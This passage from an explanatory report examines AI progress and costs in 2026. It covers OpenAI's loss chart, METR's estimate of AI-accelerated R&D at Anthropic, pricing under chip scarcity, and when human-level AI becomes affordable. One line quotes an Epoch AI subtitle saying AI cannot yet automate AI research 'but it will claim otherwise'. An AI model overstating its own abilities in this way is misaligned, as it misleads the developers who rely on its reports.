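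*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI systems doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. A model known as Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the accumulated human research all at once, and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for one or more larger training runs, since outsiders estimate that the biggest take three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

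Some features of the chart fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. OpenAI could therefore already reach about GPT-5.5's loss before the break, at least with a big enough model. Part of the steep fall in 2026 is a return to that level, though the newest models have a much lower loss.

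Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the chart would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what came after. The tokenizer change would not explain a fall in loss among models that share a tokenizer. The test also consists only of code, so OpenAI could have lowered the loss by putting more code into the training data, without an equal improvement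 on other text.

Benchmark scores don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why the loss departs from its trend while two indexes of overall capability, ECI and MCI, do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A new model might predict text much better than an older one but gain less from a long chain of reasoning, which would keep its final ability on the old trend. METR presents this as a rough idea that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its main research.

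### Why a lower loss doesn't mean a lower bill

Pretraining loss measures the quality of a model, not what it costs to run, and the two can move in opposite directions:

| What the developer does | Pretraining loss | Running cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a larger model by the same method | Falls | Rises |
| Improves the method and keeps the model's size | Falls | Stays the same |
| Improves the method and trains a smaller model | Stays the same | Falls |

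Only the last row closes an affordability gap, and OpenAI's chart would show it as no progress. If GPT-5.5 is much smaller than GPT-4.5, matching its loss was a large gain in efficiency, but the chart doesn't show the models' sizes or running costs. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. That would separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, but it still wouldn't show the cost of inference.

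The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Reinforcement learning affects how many tokens a model uses on a task, so a developer could halve those tokens, which account for much of the cost of an AI researcher, without changing the loss.

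### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far took place at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

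This estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the older Anthropic models were better than their scores suggested, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

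METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half once research compute is counted. If AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has a reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips speed up progress too. By the formula above, when research labor and research compute both double, the pace doubles, but labor accounts for only 55% of the rise. It would be a mistake to credit AI with the whole rise when judging whether a system can make itself cheaper on the chips its developer already has, even if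 Anthropic bought the additional chips because of AI.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, contains a different objection. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, in late 2025, and each company's pace stayed about constant after its speedup. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

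Epoch AI also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The acceleration appeared in three of four measures, but not in WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on such problems in their recent training. A change in what developers train for can therefore look like a general acceleration.

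Anthropic's unreleased models are some evidence that its progress goes beyond a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend, and doing so raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models don't rule out nostalgebraist's reading, in which the pace itself rose once.

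If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, and the same speedup applied to running costs, those costs would fall five- to sevenfold a year instead of threefold. A system that was ten times too expensive would then become affordable in 14 to 17 months instead of 25. However, no published record shows that the speedup applies to running costs. These gains also come from using many cheap agents, and a developer could run far fewer copies of a system that costs ten times as much as a person.

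Public contests, where anyone can check the results, have shown less change. In August, METR examined long-running records of algorithmic improvement, including the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar contest with small images. It found no appreciable acceleration, even though AI had contributed to both contests. By contrast, discoveries of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities had clearly sped up.

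### Whether AI can do the whole job

Epoch AI has instead tested whether models can replace the people who do the work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 report by Kelly Hong, it gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on its capability index. A model can therefore have a high index score without being an automated researcher.

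Epoch AI's staff study AI and write about it but don't maintain the software that serves a billion users, so a model could fail their test and still be good at rewriting kernels. A model could also speed up an employee it can't replace, so the result doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic.

David Owen and Lynette Bye's October article for Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers in its subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research at a leading developer, each with a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Rescoring the tasks every few months would show which parts of the job still need people. The tasks relevant to running costs are those involved in distillation, inference code and choosing what to improve.

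### Measurements that would show the loop directly

A developer could test for the loop with records it probably already has, or could easily start keeping:

1. **Serving cost at constant quality.** The developer would run a fixed set of long research tasks every month, on the same type and number of chips, and record the full cost of reaching a fixed success rate. It would need to keep some tasks secret, so that nobody could train on them.
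2. **AI's share of the savings.** Similar teams would work on the same system with and without the newest AI, and AI would get credit only for the extra savings.
3. **What happens to the freed chips.** The developer would record how many more AI researchers it ran because of each saving, and how much they found. Without this link, AI is making the system cheaper but the system isn't feeding its own improvement.
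4. **The time between halvings.** If each halving of the cost comes sooner than the last while staff and chips stay fixed, the feedback is strong enough to accelerate by itself.

Surveys of staff are a weak substitute. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticized the company's internal survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions. The summary also recorded one missing answer as a "no". Even careful official statements can leave out a lot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in the private version of the report, called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

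Developers may be reluctant to publish their running costs, because the figures would help competitors, as well as customers negotiating prices. They could instead publish the costs as an index that starts at 100, and let an evaluator with inside access check the underlying figures.

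## Whether the gains would go to lower cost and reach outside users

The earlier estimate that AI researchers would close a tenfold gap about three months sooner assumed that everyone at the developer worked on lowering running costs. A developer might prefer to build a stronger model instead. Even if it cut its costs, it might not cut its prices.

### One improvement can lower the cost or raise the quality

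Suppose a human-level AI costs $3,000 per hour of expert work, ten times the human price, and its developer then makes inference ten times as efficient. The developer can now run the same system for $300 an hour, or keep paying $3,000 and use ten times as much inference on each task in the hope of better results.

| Use of a tenfold efficiency gain | Cost of an hour of expert work | Inference per task |
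|---|---|---|
| All on lower cost | $300 | unchanged |
| Split evenly | $950 | 3.2 times as much |
| All on better results | $3,000 | 10 times as much |

Only the first choice closes the gap. But a developer can offer a cheap version and a strong one at the same time, because it can use the same software improvements in both. It does have to divide its chips and its researchers' time between them.

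Better kernels and scheduling lower the cost of running a model whether the developer wants cheaper AI or smarter AI. But most of a further tenfold saving would probably have to come from distillation and shorter reasoning, which usually require work on a particular system. A developer that cared only about ability might therefore skip the work that would reduce the cost most.

It would still have some reason to do that work, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of inference, and inference that uses less compute allows more training on the same chips.

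Some changes also raise quality and lower cost at the same time. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes better ways for GPT-5.6 Sol to keep its earlier reasoning and manage its context. These changes left the model itself the same but raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

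### What each aim is worth

Going by earlier estimates, halving Anthropic's running costs would be worth roughly as much as a stronger model that brought its revenue growth forward by a little over two months, or by about four and a half months when chips are scarce. Halving its $16 billion inference bill would save $8 billion a year, or free computing that could bring in $16 billion if customers were waiting for it. Bringing revenue growth forward by a month would be worth about $3.5 billion after computing costs.

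A shortage of chips also makes a stronger model less profitable, because the developer can't serve all the customers the model attracts. Sevilla suggests that a shortage may lead AI companies to work harder on serving models efficiently.

A developer has unusually strong reasons to cut the cost of a system that is ten times too expensive. At $3,000 an hour the system has few buyers, but at $300 it can compete for every expert's job. A smarter version that still costs $3,000 would need to do work that experts can't do, or do their work far faster. Some buyers would pay for that, and a developer afraid of losing to a rival might choose the smarter version even if cutting costs would bring in more buyers.

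### What OpenAI did with its savings

OpenAI has cut prices mostly for customers with simple tasks, and has let customers who need its best model pay more for faster answers. On July 30, 2026, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the price of the mid-tier model, Terra, by 20%. For Sol, the strongest of the three, it offered a mode with up to 2.5 times the usual speed at twice the price.

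The savings that OpenAI credited to its models can't explain most of Luna's price cut. Even if all three savings described earlier compounded, they would reduce serving costs by only about 42%. The rest must have come from other savings or a smaller profit margin.

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Customers would not pay for failures, but OpenAI could keep more of the savings when its costs fall. If a person would charge $240 for a task, OpenAI could charge $200 whether its own cost was $100 or $10.

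### Prices when chips are scarce

In spring 2026, Anthropic didn't have enough capacity to meet demand, and Axios reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that frequent downtime pushed some business customers to competitors. Anthropic reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at other times. A developer short of capacity can also raise its price until customers want only as much as its chips can supply.

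Suppose an AI costs $50 an hour to run but sells for $150, because at any lower price customers would want more hours than the chips can provide. Better software then doubles the hours those chips can provide and halves the running cost to $25. If demand otherwise stays the same, the developer can sell all the new hours at:

new price = old price × 2^(−1 ÷ e)

Here e is roughly the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%.

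| e | New price | New running cost | Price ÷ running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $38 | $25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | $75 | $25 | 3 |
| 2 | $106 | $25 | 4.2 |

If customers respond strongly to lower prices, the developer can fill the extra capacity with only a small price cut and keep much of the saving. At e = 2, its running cost falls by half but the price falls by only 29%.

Demand for AI seems to grow quickly as new uses become practical. Friar writes that "when the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing". Agents add to demand because they reread a lot of text. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

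Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. If better software also cuts the computing power needed for each level of quality to a third every year, capacity at that quality would grow about tenfold a year, roughly matching the growth in demand. The comparison is loose because the demand figures count tokens from both large and small models and cover a period when many prices changed.

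Prices later in 2026 suggest that scarcity doesn't always keep AI expensive. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 in September, a 41% drop, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Chips were still scarce in November, when Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) said demand still exceeded supply. Part of the drop in price came from businesses switching to cheaper models. The best models' share of their usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut prices.

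Prices can even be below the cost of running the model. The Next Web points out that companies set subscription prices for people typing questions, so a subscriber who runs many agents can use far more computing than the subscription pays for.

A mark-up delays affordability for outside buyers, but perhaps only by months. Sevilla guesses that OpenAI sells its GPT models at a 50% gross margin, which makes the price twice the cost of serving them. If the mark-up stays the same while costs fall threefold a year, the price reaches any given level about eight months after the developer's cost does. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the delay is about three months. The rough estimate for 2025 puts the list price at twelve times the running cost, which implies a delay of about two years and three months at the slower rate.

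### Keeping the cheap copies inside

A developer might also keep the system for itself. By the earlier calculation, OpenAI could justify running an AI researcher that cost up to about nine times as much as a human expert, but most customers would pay no more than the human price. While the AI's cost fell from nine times the human price to matching it, the AI could be worth using inside OpenAI and too expensive almost everywhere else. This period would last two years if costs fell threefold a year and about 11 months if they fell tenfold a year.

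Developers already use models before they sell them. If Willison is right about the jump in OpenAI's internal spending, the company's researchers had access to GPT-6 Astra for several weeks before its release.

But a developer has little reason to keep every cheap copy for itself. In the earlier formula, running AI researchers never takes more than 30% of the chips divided between them and experiments. Customers also provide much of the money for new chips.

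Competition limits how long one company can hold back an ability or charge a high price for it. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But if a competitor's human-level model needed the same huge amount of inference, outsiders would find it just as hard to afford.

### How many agents the chips could run

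In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips made with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best current models (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*). Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Because AI chip production depends on the supply of this memory, Epoch AI used projected shipments to estimate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Delays in building data centers could postpone the date when all the chips are running.

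An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. Because agents can run all week, 33 to 171 million of them would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, but they would not necessarily do the same work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two leading models scored an average of 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's staff.

If a human-level system needs 10 or 100 times as much computing for an hour of human work as one of these agents uses in an hour, the workforce shrinks by the same factor:

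| Computing per hour of human work | Human-equivalents worldwide | With 10% of the chips | With 6% of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as one agent | 140–720 million | 14–72 million | 830,000–4.3 million |
| 10 times as much | 14–72 million | 1.4–7.2 million | 83,000–430,000 |
| 100 times as much | 1.4–7.2 million | 140,000–720,000 | 8,300–43,000 |

The third column describes one large developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. The last column assumes that the developer gives 6% of its chips to AI researchers, as in Dean's forecast for late 2027. Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents fall within the bottom row, so even a system that needs 100 times as much computing could supply a very large research staff.

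The first human-level AI could not supply the whole economy. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. At 100 times the computing, all the chips in the world could replace between 1% and 7% of them, even if the chips were used for nothing else. Buyers would compete for the few AI workers available, and the price would stay close to what the best-paid people earn. Someone who wanted help with a $30-an-hour job would have to wait for more chips or better software, even if the running cost had already fallen below $30.

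These numbers depend heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Longer contexts would reduce the number of agents. In Sevilla's calculation, the same chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens when each request has 128,000 input tokens instead of 8,000.

The shortage of computing for today's agents could turn into a surplus. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the new computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. To sell all of that 20% for $1 trillion, they would have to cut prices by about 60% to 80%. A human-level system that needed much more computing than today's agents could use up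 the surplus.

### Arriving in 2028 and affordable in 2030

In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one commenter imagined that human-level AI might exist in 2028 but be economical to deploy only in 2030. In a second version, an automated coder arrives in 2031 and becomes economical in 2035. The commenter assumed that a fixed level of ability gets 90% cheaper each year, or tenfold. The length of the wait then determines how expensive the system must be at first:

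| Yearly fall in cost | Starting cost ratio for a two-year wait | For a four-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3 | 8 |
| 3-fold | 9 | 81 |
| 4.6-fold | 21 | 450 |
| 10-fold | 100 | 10,000 |
| 13-fold | 170 | 29,000 |

A two-year wait is plausible if costs fall threefold a year, since the AI would then start at nine times the cost of a human expert, close to the 10 times that Greenblatt supposed. At the commenter's rate of tenfold a year, a two-year wait would require the AI to start at $30,000 for an hour of work that a human expert does for $300. A four-year wait would require it to start at $3 million an hour, or $120 million for a 40-hour week.

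Since the gains from extra inference level off, a developer probably couldn't reach human level that early by spending 10,000 times as much. A forecaster who replied to the comment gave the example of GPT-4o, which leveled off at tasks of about ten minutes. Epoch AI also notes that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. But a four-year wait is possible at a much lower starting ratio if costs fall slowly.

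The forecaster also objected to the dates. Their definition of an automated coder requires it to be efficient enough to use, so they would say it arrived in 2035 and call the 2031 system a very expensive replication of its abilities.

When an AI becomes affordable also depends on who is buying it. Suppose an AI costs $3,000 per hour of human work in 2028 and gets ten times cheaper each year. By the earlier threshold, its developer could use it profitably within a few weeks. It would cost the same as a $300-an-hour expert in 2029 and a $30-an-hour worker in 2030. So the commenter's two-year wait could be right for ordinary jobs even if the wait for AI research were close to zero.

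These dates apply to the 2028 system. Its developer will probably have released stronger ones by then, and the newest could still be expensive. If each new system starts at ten times the human price for the hardest work it can do, and then gets ten times cheaper every year, the cost ratios are:

| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 system | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2029 system | | 10 | 1 |
| 2030 system | | | 10 |

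By 2030 an employer could buy the abilities of the 2028 system for a tenth of what people charge. Someone who looked only at the newest system each year would see a ratio of 10 every time and wrongly conclude that AI was getting no cheaper.
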